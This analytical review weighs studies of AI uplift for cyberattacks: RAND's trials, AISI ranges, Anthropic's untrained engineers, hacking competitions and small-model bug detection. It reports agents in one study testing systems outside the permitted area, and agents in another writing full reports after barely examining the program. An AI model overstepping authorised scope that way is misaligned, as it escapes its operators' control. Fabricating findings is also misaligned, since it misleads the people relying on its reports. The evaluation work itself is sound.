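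Each participant had an hour to take over a practice machine with the help of a search engine, then another hour to take over a different machine with the help of both the search engine and the model. The model ran in a chat window, with no moderation and no connection to the practice machines. The researchers divided each attack into four phases: finding out what was running on the target, identifying a possible vulnerability, exploiting it, and gaining full control. Participants timed themselves, and a reviewer checked their claims against records of what they had typed.

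Novices completed 32 phases without the model and 39 with it, an increase of 22%. On average, each novice completed roughly one of four possible phases in each hour. Novices who reached the same checkpoint in both hours got there about nine minutes faster with the model, on average. Experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model and were less than two minutes faster. None of these differences was statistically significant (p = 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts), and no novice gained full control of a machine in either hour.

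The design makes even the 22% hard to interpret. Meta randomised which machine people attacked first, but everyone worked without AI in the first hour and with it in the second. Novices may have improved only because they had just spent an hour practising. The experts had the same practice and did slightly worse, which counts a little against that explanation, but they also had less to learn from an easy machine. Other flaws could have hidden a benefit from the AI. Some sessions may have run into people's next meetings, and one participant waited for the model to finish its answers because they thought the researchers would want the complete output.

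Meta's analysis of completion times was better than a comparison of only those who finished, because it tracked the share of people who had still not completed a phase after each minute and so included those who never did. On the second phase, identifying a vulnerability, novices with the model appeared to have a substantial advantage, but this was not significant either. In most of the phases that novices completed faster with the model, they saved little time. This looks rather like RAND's onboarding effect, in which AI helps early on but stops helping before the attack is complete.

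Across the study, people's opinions of the model had almost no correlation with their measured improvement. Of the 31 novices, 22 said they had learned faster or more efficiently with it, and novices reported a significant drop in mental effort. A survey asking beginners whether AI had made them better hackers would probably get an enthusiastic yes even if it had not.

Wan and colleagues call the uplift for novices and experts "negligible" in the main text. They are more cautious in the appendix, and I think rightly so, explaining that the study cannot show whether the improvement came from the model, chance or some unmeasured bias. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* also acknowledges that the study could detect only large effects. Calling the uplift negligible treats a nonsignificant result as evidence of little or no effect, a mistake common enough in psychology to have its own literature. *Nonsignificance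 misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* argues that an effect of exactly zero is rare, so the useful questions are about the effect's direction and size.

### From 2025 chatbots to later agents

The guidelines for AI trials recommend treating a single study as information about one combination of people, tasks and AI. In RAND's trial, volunteers spent up to eight hours on practice targets with commercial chatbots from 2025, which sometimes refused to help. Under those conditions, AI did not give novices a dependable way to complete a difficult attack, but it probably helped some of them get started. It is unclear whether AI also raised the number who could finish an easy attack, although a moderate increase fits the data at least as well as no increase.

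None of this carries over to the agents that people can use now, partly because the models have improved. AISI reported that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would have grown a little more than threefold in the eight months between the newest models in the trial and RAND's later test of an agent. AISI notes that METR's results imply a doubling every 4.2 months for software tasks in general. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra models had beaten AISI's most difficult cyber range by December 2026.

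Better models could change the result even for people who still use a chat window. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined transcripts from the 2025 biology trial, which had also found no significant uplift. The models had frequently given novices wrong advice, which suggests that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If wrong advice also held back some of RAND's novices, repeating RAND's trial with similar novices and 2026 chatbots could show a larger uplift.

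An agent also carries out the later steps of a chain, where the gains of RAND's novices shrank, so a novice's weakness at those steps matters much less. The trial did not test novices with agents, so its results for novices with chatbots are not an upper limit on what novices can do with agents.

RAND's participants provide a useful human baseline for those tests. Nearly all of them, including people with some security background, failed to complete the harder chains within eight hours. Claude Code later solved each of the same challenges in under an hour.

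## What can a non-expert do by handing the task to an AI agent?

By April 2026, an agent that anyone could buy had completed every challenge from RAND's trial. Many novices could probably now do the same by running that agent, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### RAND's re-test

Sperisen and colleagues ran Claude Code with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agent needed less than an hour for each challenge, compared with the eight hours that the trial's participants had, and the whole set cost less than $20 in model fees. The prompts required no security knowledge, and a person stepped in only to work around programs that had stopped responding.

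These figures may be slightly too low if they include the run in which one model built on another's progress. But even three times the reported cost would be under $60, so the error would matter little.

A bigger limitation is that RAND's practice targets were weak. Its result is good evidence about attacks on such systems but provides little evidence about attacks on strong ones. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6, one of the two models that broke RAND's targets, had a success rate near zero when Anthropic asked it to develop exploits on its own. It turned flaws in Firefox, a well-maintained browser, into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts.

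Sperisen and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched real systems "very soon, if not now". This is plausible for a neglected machine with an old, well-documented flaw, since the agent can write its own attack code. It is less well supported for an unpatched machine on a monitored network, because RAND's targets were passive. The report also acknowledges that tests of attack alone leave out any help AI gives defenders.

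### Would a novice have got the same result?

No novices took part in the re-test, but Sperisen and colleagues conclude that people without any security expertise can now solve all the challenges in under an hour if they can install Claude Code. That conclusion is about what novices can do with the agent, while the re-test measured what the agent can do. The wording in this field makes the two easy to confuse. For instance, *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) tests agents working alone and defines "help" as autonomous performance, not an improvement in what people can do.

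To get the agent's result, a novice would have to install it, give it a suitable task, keep it running and recognise when it had succeeded:

P(novice succeeds) = P(installs it) × P(asks for the right thing) × P(agent solves it) × P(keeps it running and recognises success)

RAND tested only the third of these four steps. Suppose that step succeeds 95% of the time, and novices manage the other three 80%, 90% and 80% of the time. About 55% of novices would then complete all four. If they managed each of the other three only half the time, about 12% would.

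Almost nobody finished the harder challenges in the trial, so even a 12% success rate would be a large improvement. The agent's results therefore suggest that it would help novices with those challenges even if they used it very clumsily. That inference is less secure for the easiest chain, where the 18-point uplift means that at least 18% of the novices with chatbots finished. If clumsy use cut the agent's success rate to 12%, novices would do better with the old chatbots.

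Sperisen and colleagues at RAND accept that some non-technical people may find installing and running Claude Code daunting, but argue that this barrier is falling quickly, partly because chatbots can talk people through it. That seems right, because installing a commercial program is an ordinary task, and a novice who gets stuck can describe the problem to a chatbot without knowing anything about security.

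The hung processes are a slightly better objection, because a chatbot can't help until the novice notices that something is wrong. But most computer users have restarted a frozen program, so the hung processes would probably slow novices down more often than stop them.

The researchers also knew that every challenge had a solution, so they had good reason to try again if a run stalled. A novice attacking a real company might conclude, perhaps correctly, that there was no way in. The re-test is therefore a poor guide to real targets. This doesn't make the comparison with the trial unfair, because the trial's participants could presumably also assume that their challenges were solvable.

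Novices also don't need the agent to be reliable on this kind of task. If it solved a challenge in only half of its runs, five runs would give a 97% chance of at least one success, and the novice could tell which run had worked by checking for the hidden string.

At least one beginner has reportedly overcome these obstacles outside a laboratory. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes an inexperienced criminal who breached 14 companies while the agents did most of the work.

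### Agents on a better-protected network

AISI's Zero Energy range has some of the defences that RAND wants targets to have in future tests. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the range ran automated protection on its machines but had no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. AISI gave the agents an objective and no further guidance. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

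A beginner could afford either run. But an attack that lasts 15 hours gives a security team time to notice it, and the test can't show whether a team would have. The objective was also quite technical, since it specified exactly what kind of control over which part of the network counted as success, and a beginner might not know to ask for that. AISI also ran the test without the safeguards that a member of the public would face. As Zorz notes, AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

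### Anthropic's untrained engineers

Carlini and colleagues report that non-experts at Anthropic, engineers with "no formal security training", asked Claude Mythos Preview to look overnight for flaws that would let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, and woke up to a complete, working exploit. Because the engineers were asleep, they could not have helped the model when it got stuck. That puts the case at A4 on the automation scale that Lbath and colleagues use.

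Anthropic's statement doesn't give the number of engineers, nights or failures, so the success rate could be almost anything. If the engineers made three requests and all three worked, Mythos Preview would be very reliable. But if they made 100 requests, each with a 3% chance of working, Anthropic would still expect about three successes and could truthfully publish the same sentence. Even a 3% success rate would matter, because a criminal can also leave a computer running for 100 nights, though each exploit would cost much more to get.

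Failed runs can account for most of the cost, so someone who hears only about a successful run would badly underestimate the total. In Anthropic's search of one operating system, the run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but all thousand runs together cost nearly $20,000.

It's also unclear how much the engineers benefited from working at Anthropic, where they could ask a security researcher which program to try, or borrow a colleague's scaffold. Other staff had built scaffolds that let Mythos Preview turn vulnerabilities into exploits without human intervention. An engineer who started one of these before going to bed would be relying on weeks of someone else's expert work. If the engineers simply typed a request into Claude Code, the result would be much better evidence of what an outsider could do.

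"No formal security training" also covers a wide range of people. Professional programmers can set up a program, read an error message and probably tell a real exploit from a broken one. Some of these engineers may also have learned about security informally. The engineers resemble RAND's technical participants more than its novices.

Anthropic also did not report how difficult the flaws were to exploit. A neglected program that no specialist has examined may contain flaws that are easy to exploit, while an attack on a modern browser usually requires combining several. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details, because more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched. But it published the statement on the day it announced the model, so the examples are unlikely to be typical. The account shows that engineers without security training have obtained working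 exploits this way, but not how often.

### A reporter's first vulnerability

*I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how Greg Otto, who writes for the computer security news site CyberScoop and had no coding experience, used two free AI models to find, test and report a software flaw in six hours. The flaw was in WPIDE, a plugin for the widely used website-building system WordPress. WPIDE had more than 40,000 active installations. An outside company validated the flaw within 24 hours of receiving the report, and the flaw now has a CVE number.

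At least at the start, the AI gave instructions and Otto carried them out without knowing what some of the technical terms meant, whereas Anthropic's engineers delegated the job to the AI. Otto's use of the AI was assistance, level A1 on the same scale, and resembles what participants did in RAND's trial. The case therefore offers some evidence that chatbots had also become much more useful to beginners by late 2026, but it is weak because Otto and RAND's participants worked on completely different tasks.

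The flaw may have been easier to find because a related one was already public. Otto's technical report, *WPIDE ≤ 3.6.4* (2026), classes it as an incomplete fix for a vulnerability that became public in July 2026, meaning that the developers had not fully repaired a known weakness in the same part of the plugin. Although the developers did not know about the new flaw, looking for it was probably closer to working on an N-day than to searching untouched code. If Otto or the models had the July record early on, they would have had much less searching to do.

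Otto's report rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. That score measures how much damage an attacker could do, not how hard the flaw was to discover, and a serious flaw can be easy to spot.

WordPress plugins also seem to contain many serious flaws. Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality* describes an AI system that researchers at TrendAI and CHT Security built in three days. It found more than 300 critical zero-days in plugins during 72 hours of scanning. A beginner who finds one flaw there has not shown that they can find flaws in an operating system. But attackers don't earn more because a flaw was hard to find, and an easily found flaw in a plugin used by 40,000 websites still puts those sites at risk.

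Otto's job helped, but it is hard to tell how much. Otto claims an "elemental grasp" of how the security industry works, which is more than most people have. Someone who covers security for a living knows that plugins have vulnerabilities, that companies accept reports about them, and roughly what a convincing report contains. But this knowledge doesn't replace the ability to read code, which the AI seems to have supplied. AI also helped write the technical report.

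Even if Otto was the only beginner who tried, one success in one attempt is weak evidence. It makes a success rate below 5% look unlikely, but it fits fairly well with any rate from 5% to 100%. Other beginners have almost certainly tried too, and failures are less likely to become public, because a reporter who spent six hours on this and found nothing would have much less to write about.

There was also no control group. Given how unfamiliar the basic terms were, Otto seems unlikely to have found the flaw in six hours with only a search engine, so the AI probably accounts for most of the success. However, Otto only had to produce a validated report, and did not have to make money from the flaw or attack a live site whose owner might notice.

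### What the person still has to do

Someone still has to choose a target and a goal. RAND's researchers and AISI supplied both. Otto took advice on the target from one of the models, Google's Gemini Flash 3.8, so choosing a target no longer depends entirely on the user's own knowledge. The user also has to obtain the agent, pay for it and get it to accept the request.

Checking the result used to be a serious obstacle, and people still do it in much professional work. The researchers who scanned WordPress plugins verified every finding by hand. *From AI Agents to RCE* (Lair, 2026) describes a search by the security company Quarkslab in which a human researcher guided the agents and validated the findings. Anthropic hired professionals to check reports of the most serious flaws before it sent the reports to maintainers.

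Software can increasingly do this job too. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, from November 2026, describes an automated system that found, validated and wrote patches for 948 vulnerabilities in Linux, an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per vulnerability. Anthropic's contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed, so judging severity may not need a specialist for much longer. But specialists built these systems, and a beginner benefits only when someone turns that work into a product the beginner can get.

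An attacker can also skip some of the checking. A company that reports flaws has to confirm that each one is real, because false reports waste the maintainers' time. If nine of an attacker's ten supposed exploits fail on a practice copy, the attacker loses a little money and can still use the tenth.

Failed attempts are riskier against a live system, where each one may set off an alert. Carnegie Mellon CyLab's *Skill or Shortcut?* reports that some participants in its 2026 hacking competition used AI agents, and that the logs show large numbers of incorrect answers submitted faster than a person could by hand. Some of this behaviour led to disqualification. A company's security team would presumably notice similar behaviour if it was monitoring the network. Keeping an agent from being detected may therefore be one of the skills a beginner still lacks.

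A practice challenge also ends when the agent finds the hidden string, but a criminal whose agent has broken in still has to find something worth stealing, turn it into money and avoid arrest. Some of that work may suit an agent too, though RAND's re-test and the two accounts of non-experts did not cover it.

### What a trial of novices with agents would measure

No trial of novices using current agents seems to have been published between RAND's re-test in June 2026 and early December. For such a trial, researchers would have to recruit people without security training and randomly assign them to different tools. The final comparison in the table below needs no extra volunteers, because researchers can run the agent themselves.

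| Comparison | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Novices with an agent, against novices with only a search engine | The total uplift from an agent |
| Novices with an agent, against novices with a chatbot that uses the same model | The effect of delegating the work, separate from the effect of a better model |
| Novices who must install the agent, against novices who find it already running | How much of a barrier installation is |
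| Novices with an agent, against the agent with a researcher's beginner-style prompt | How much success is lost or gained when a real beginner is in charge |

If agents help as much as RAND's re-test suggests, a small trial could detect the total uplift over a search engine. Suppose that 2% of novices complete a hard challenge with a search engine and 60% complete it with an agent. A trial with twelve people per group would then have a better than 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If 30% completed it with a current chatbot, researchers would need about 39 people per group to detect the further gain from using an agent.

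Such small groups could show that agents help, but not measure precisely how much. With 12 people and an observed success rate of about 60%, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 32% to 88%. With 100 people, it would run from about 50% to 70%. The wider interval might be enough for a company deciding whether to worry, but forecasting the number of successful attackers would require the narrower one.

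Researchers should start timing before installation and count people who give up at that stage as failures. They should also record every time a novice steps in, what it cost to run the agent, and whether anyone received help from another person. These records would show where the process breaks down, which a pass or fail result would hide. They would also let researchers answer the questions Anthropic's statement leaves open.

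Some targets in the trial should be impossible to break into. RAND's challenges could all be solved, so the re-test could not show whether a user would recognise a false claim of success or waste three days on a secure machine. The researchers could ask each novice at the end whether the attack had worked, then compare the answer with what had happened. This may be the most useful measurement in the trial for tasks of finding an unknown flaw, because the novice has no hidden string to check when deciding which report to believe.

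A final set of targets should have defenders who can respond. The trial would record how often novices succeed before the defenders stop them, and whether novices with agents trigger alerts sooner than novices without them. To keep the comparison fair, the same defenders should face every group without knowing which tools the attackers have. This part would be expensive, but the version without defenders could be small and last only a day or two, so researchers could afford to repeat it when a new model came out.

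## Do beginners gain more from AI than skilled people?

On the easiest chain in RAND's trial, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants, but the trial was too small to confirm that difference. Other studies suggest that beginners gain more on fairly easy tasks and on tasks that an agent can finish alone. Skilled people may gain more on hard, open-ended work, but there is less evidence for that.

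### Levelling and multiplying

Beginners may gain more from AI than experts because the model supplies knowledge that experts already have. Alternatively, experts may gain more because they give the model better directions and notice when its answers are wrong.

If giving AI to both beginners and experts narrows the gap between them, many more people should become capable of an attack. If it widens the gap, the main danger would come from people who could already attack and could now take on more targets or better-defended ones.

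To decide between the two, researchers need to compare the gains:

difference in uplift = (experts with AI − experts without) − (novices with AI − novices without)

A negative result is evidence that AI helps beginners more (levelling), and a positive one is evidence that it helps skilled people more (multiplying). The calculation requires four groups, beginners and skilled people each with and without AI, and only one of the studies below has all four.

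### Novices who caught up

That study, *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), is about reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. The researchers recruited 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts. Each person analysed two programs of 400 to 500 lines and explained in writing how to reach a hidden string. The researchers randomly chose which program came with AI help, from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They graded each explanation out of eight and divided the score by the minutes spent.

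Novices earned about 0.04 points per minute without AI and 0.07 with it, a gain of 98% when calculated from the unrounded rates (p = 0.03). Experts barely improved. Elsewhere the paper gives a novice rate of 0.06, which is probably an average over both conditions, because the scores printed beside it are. The paper seems to present it as the rate without AI, which would reduce the novices' gain to about 17%.

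This is the best evidence for levelling, but the novices had two years of experience on average, so they were hardly beginners. The gains also seem to have been uneven, since novices made up five of the ten best performers with AI and nine of the ten worst.

The AI was also better at explaining code than at finding flaws in it. Participants who made more use of a button that asked the AI to find vulnerabilities tended to understand the programs less well. The button may not have caused this, since people who were already confused may have pressed it more often. But three participants reported a nonexistent flaw that the AI had suggested, after spending more than three times as long as average on that code.

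*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed a single novice, who was also one of the paper's two authors. The student had about six years of experience running computer systems but had never tried a hacking challenge. Using an agent built on Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7, the student solved four of five challenges from an Austrian national competition. One of the solved challenges was rated hard, and only two of the four surveyed competitors who tried it had solved it.

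The student was not always fast. One beginner challenge took seven hours and 19 attempts, while the surveyed competitors averaged 1.8 hours and about four attempts. The case shows that someone with a technical job and an early agent could compete with people who had practised. How much the agent contributed is unclear, because nobody knows how the student would have done without it. Most of the 29 surveyed competitors also had some experience using AI.

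### Users who got less out of the same model

In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) observed 41 participants, mostly undergraduates, in a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest with 17 new challenges. All participants could use the same chat assistant, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 or Haiku 3.5. The researchers asked participants about their security knowledge and AI experience, and treated these as separate skills.

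The highest scorers had a lot of both security knowledge and AI experience. Of the people who knew little about security, 91% of those with a lot of AI experience solved several challenges, while 85% of those with little AI experience solved one or none. Based on the logs, one possible reason is that people with more AI experience succeeded at 62% of the tasks they brought to the assistant, compared with 27% for people with less. The less experienced users wrote vaguer prompts and ran into more errors and refusals.

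The study had no group without AI, so it can't measure anyone's uplift, even though the result looks as if AI multiplies existing skill. The experts might have won by just as much with only a search engine. The label "AI experience" is also misleading, because the researchers measured it by how many security challenges a person said they had solved with AI. Someone with a high score had practised security as well as prompting.

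Some of the weakest teams repeatedly pasted in the whole challenge and hoped for a better answer, which worked about 13% of the time. One participant with no security experience did much better by asking the assistant to explain unfamiliar ideas and then using the explanations in later requests. They solved several challenges and came second among participants with no experience.

The logs support only half of the multiplying hypothesis. Experts did seem to direct the model better, by telling it what they suspected and what they had already seen, but there is little sign that they checked its work more carefully. Most participants had said beforehand that they would want to understand a command before running it. Yet participants, including the experienced ones, typically returned with the output 23 seconds after the assistant suggested a command, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions.

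Tang and colleagues also gave the challenges to agents running on the same three models. The best agent solved 12 of the 17 for less than $100 in fees and would have come second among the human teams. When its developers gave it occasional help with the five it had failed, it solved two more and would have come first. In one of those cases, a helper with experience in reverse engineering saw that the agent was stuck on an irrelevant problem. Human skill therefore still helped, although the agent might have solved one of the two on another unaided try.

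### Experienced testers with an agent

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing, which means breaking into computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. They matched the participants in pairs and randomly chose one member of each pair to have AI help. That person could use Claude Code running on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while the other had no AI. Each person had eight hours to attack a copy of the same practice network. Experts then checked the reported weaknesses and scored each from one to eight points by severity.

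Participants with AI averaged 66 points, compared with 27 for those without. The AI user did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. Thirteen AI users got from the outer part of the network to the inner part, but only three of the others did. Experienced people can therefore gain a lot from AI, although the reverse-engineering study might suggest otherwise.

Yu and colleagues do not break the scores down by experience, so it is unknown whether the less experienced testers gained more. Each group also had only one person at the lowest of the four experience levels. AI may have narrowed the gap between the best and the typical scores among these testers. The best score was about 12 times the median without AI (158 against 13) and about 2.4 times the median with it (135 against 56.5).

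People may also have helped the agent. When the researchers ran it once on its own, it scored 76, more than the average person using it, but did not reach the inner network. A single run is weak evidence, because even an agent that could get in 65% of the time, as often as the people using it did, would fail about a third of the time.

Among the AI users, those who intervened more tended to score higher. Two of them used about the same amount of computing, but one intervened 14 times and scored 12, while the other intervened 83 times and scored 135. This fits the multiplying hypothesis, but success may also lead to more interventions, because a successful attack gives the user more to decide about.

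### NeuroGrid

The largest comparison comes from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour competition that the company Hack The Box ran in November 2025. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams on the same 36 challenges. In a press release about the results, Hack The Box (2026) said that AI "levels the playing field", while IT Brief New Zealand headlined its report *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026).

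The argument that AI narrows the gap between beginners and skilled people is based on solve rates. Overall, teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of teams without it. The ratio was 2.84 among the top quarter of each group, 2.3 among the top tenth and 1.69 among the top twentieth. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32.

The AI teams' advantage also varied with difficulty. AI teams solved 42.6% of the Very Easy challenges, compared with 19.1% for human-only teams. On Easy challenges, the rates were 20.1% and 5.9%. Hack The Box also calculated the AI-to-human ratio for each challenge, and these ratios averaged 2.4 on Very Easy challenges, 3.89 on Medium and 2.97 on Hard. Three of the challenges were not solved by any AI team.

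The argument that AI doesn't narrow the gap between weaker and stronger teams rests on speed. IT Brief New Zealand reports that lower-ranked AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops, while the top 5% were about four times as fast as their human-only counterparts. But the slower teams may not have done worse, because if AI let a weak team solve a challenge it would otherwise have abandoned, that long solve would lower its measured speed.

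The overall speed figures are also hard to trust because they conflict. Hack The Box says AI teams were 43% faster across all teams that solved challenges, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says they were slightly slower on average. Hack The Box used medians, so a few very slow AI teams might explain the difference.

A bigger problem is that teams chose their own group. Anyone entering with AI had to get an agent running and connect it to the competition, which probably put off people who were only curious. About 73% of AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of human-only teams. Among teams that solved at least one, the solve rate was 27% for AI teams and 16% for human-only teams, a ratio of only 1.7. Much of the AI teams' headline advantage may therefore come from having fewer casual entrants.

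The ranks don't measure the skill people had before the competition either, since they come from its results. In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca (2025) describes coming fifth among the AI teams without solving any challenges by hand. 0ca started the agents, watched for them to stop and prompted them to try something else. Building the system took skill, but an AI team can rank highly without a person who is good at hacking challenges.

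Hack The Box also sells security training, and it recommends more training in its briefing. It warns there that AI gives junior staff a "productivity illusion", in which they solve more without learning. That may be true, but NeuroGrid measured how many challenges people solved and did not test what they had learned.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from task difficulty. Suppose that a person's chance of success depends on skill plus help from AI, minus the difficulty of the task:

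P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(skill + help − difficulty)))

Suppose a novice has a skill of 0, an expert has a skill of 3, and AI adds 2 to each. The table shows what happens on an easy task (difficulty 1) and a hard one (difficulty 5).

| Person and task | Without AI | With AI | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, easy task | 27% | 73% | 46 points | 2.7 times |
| Expert, easy task | 88% | 98% | 10 points | 1.1 times |
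| Novice, hard task | 0.7% | 5% | 4 points | 7 times |
| Expert, hard task | 12% | 50% | 38 points | 4.2 times |

In percentage points, the novice gains more from the same AI on the easy task, where the expert has little room to improve. The expert gains more on the hard task because the novice starts too far behind. RAND's gains on its easiest chain fit this pattern. In relative terms, the novice gains more on both tasks, so two researchers could draw opposite conclusions from the same results on the hard task.

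This happened in NeuroGrid. The AI teams' advantage in solve rate was larger on the Very Easy challenges in percentage points (23.5, versus 14.2 on the Easy ones), but larger on the Easy challenges as a ratio (3.4, versus 2.2 on the Very Easy ones).

The table is based on the assumption that everyone gets the same help, which is doubtful for chat assistants. In Tang's contest, the help depended on what people typed. In the reverse-engineering study, prior experience with AI made no detectable difference, probably because participants seldom had to write a prompt. They made all but 75 of their 1,517 requests by using buttons with prompts that the researchers had written. A well-designed product can therefore remove some of the expert's advantage.

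An agent can remove more of it, because it needs little steering and can succeed even if its user could not. Suppose that an agent solves the hard task 60% of the time, and that its user tries separately. If their chances are independent, then

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − P(user)) × (1 − P(agent))

The novice's chance rises from under 1% to about 60%, and the expert's from 12% to about 65%, so the gap between them shrinks from 11 points to about 5. But if the agent always gets stuck at the same place, the novice gains nothing, while an expert who can see the problem may gain a lot.

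How easily the user can check the result also matters. Yu's participants had to decide for themselves what counted as a real weakness, because there was no hidden string to find. Reviewers rejected about a quarter of the findings from AI users and about a fifth of those from people without AI. Even experienced testers submitted that many bad findings, so beginners would probably struggle more on a task like this.

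### Results that may not hold for late-2026 models

The reverse-engineering result already looks dated. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave the same two programs to AI agents working alone. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 averaged 6.6 to 6.8 out of seven on one program and 6.0 to 6.2 on the other. The ten humans who earned points fastest on each program averaged 6.7 and 5.5. The agents took about 11 minutes per program, compared with 75 and 47 minutes for those humans.

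A novice who gave either program to an AI agent could now probably submit a better explanation than the average expert wrote in the original study. Experts could use the same agents, so the finding that they gain little from AI is probably out of date too. Beginners would still have to pick a good model. In 12 of the 17 runs that scored zero, the agent barely looked at the program but still wrote a full report, which a beginner might well have believed.

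The advantage that better prompts gave in Tang's contest is also likely to shrink, because current agents plan most of the intermediate steps themselves. NeuroGrid's results on Hard challenges date from November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra has since done better on Irregular's Hard challenges than on its Medium ones.

Yu's study is the most recent of those with human participants, but it used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which was not the strongest model available. The researchers chose it partly because it seldom refused authorised work. A stronger agent might reach the inner network without help, which would leave an experienced user with less to add. It might also be harder to control. Fifteen of the 20 AI users, or their agents, tested systems outside the permitted area, compared with two of the 20 people without AI. A criminal wouldn't care about permission, but an agent that tests other systems could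 set off alarms.

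## Can small, cheap models reproduce the frontier models' vulnerability findings?

Small, cheap models can recognise some of the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found if someone first shows them the right piece of code. They do much worse when they have to search for it, and they raise so many false alarms that a skilled person or a stronger model has to sort the results. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, so if they could do everything Mythos Preview did, almost anyone, including non-experts, could already have the same ability.

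### Recognising a flaw in isolated code

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it showcased several flaws the model had found. Fort, whose company AISLE sells a competing system, took two of them and extracted the function that contained each one. Fort added some background about what the code did and asked eight cheap or open-weight models whether the code was vulnerable. Each model answered a single question, without using tools or running anything.

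The first flaw was in FreeBSD, an operating system used on many servers. FreeBSD copied data from a network message into a fixed-size block of memory without checking that it would fit. All eight models flagged the flaw, including the smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

The second flaw was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD failed to reject an impossible range of numbers in a network message and could crash as a result. GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole flaw, Kimi K2 explained part of it, and the other six models did worse. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the severity of the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, wrongly called the OpenBSD code "robust". The prompt helped the models by telling them what kind of arithmetic problem to consider.

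Fort also tested a code snippet that looks like it has a well-known type of database flaw but is safe because it discards the user's input. GPT-OSS-20b correctly judged it safe, while most of the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the test called it vulnerable. Fort describes this as close to "inverse scaling", where smaller models do better. That seems too strong a claim to base on one snippet. Four of the eight cheap models also got it wrong, including GPT-OSS-120b, and Anthropic's newer Opus 4.6 got it right.

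Fort acknowledges that the models did not have to find the code, so their scores are an upper bound on how they would do in an independent search. They also did not build an exploit. When Fort asked how they would do it, several gave plausible plans, but nobody tested them. Some of the coverage was less careful. In the headline of *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, The Decoder says that small open models hunt the same bugs, although it notes in the article that the replications do not dispute Mythos Preview's overall performance.

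### Telling flawed code from repaired code

A model that calls everything vulnerable would also have flagged the FreeBSD flaw. Shortly after Fort published, a reader, Chase Brower, pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability in the FreeBSD function after the maintainers had fixed it. In response, Fort re-tested six models on both versions. They flagged the flawed version in all 18 runs, but also flagged the repaired version in 12 of 18.

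The share of flawed code that a tool flags is its sensitivity, and the share of sound code that it clears is its specificity. In this test the models had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 33%. The low specificity would ruin a real search because flawed functions are rare. Suppose that a program has 10,000 functions and 10 of them are flawed. The models would flag all 10, along with two thirds of the other 9,990, which is 6,660 false alarms. In general,

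share of alarms that are real = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

where s is the sensitivity, f is the share of sound code that the tool wrongly flags, and b is the share of all code that is flawed. Here the answer is 0.15%, or about one alarm in 667. If a reviewer needed ten minutes to dismiss each false alarm, clearing them all would take 1,110 hours. For even half of the alarms to be real, the tool would have to wrongly flag only about one sound function in a thousand.

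The figure of 6,660 is probably too high for ordinary code. A repaired function is almost identical to the flawed one, so it is about the hardest kind of safe code to recognize as safe, while most functions in a program look nothing like vulnerable code. The 18 runs also covered only six models and one function.

A small model can still raise many false alarms on more typical code. In *Look Here, Then Decide*, De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested an open-weight model with about 4 billion parameters on flawed functions and on unrelated sound ones. With a fixed cut-off, it flagged 15% of the flawed functions and 6% of the sound ones. At those rates, in the same program of 10,000 functions, it would find one or two of the 10 flaws and raise about 600 false alarms, or roughly 400 for each flaw it found.

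The same model could barely distinguish flawed functions from their repaired versions. Across 71 pairs, it scored the flawed version higher in only 30 and gave both versions the same score in 16. Some repairs changed only one word of code.

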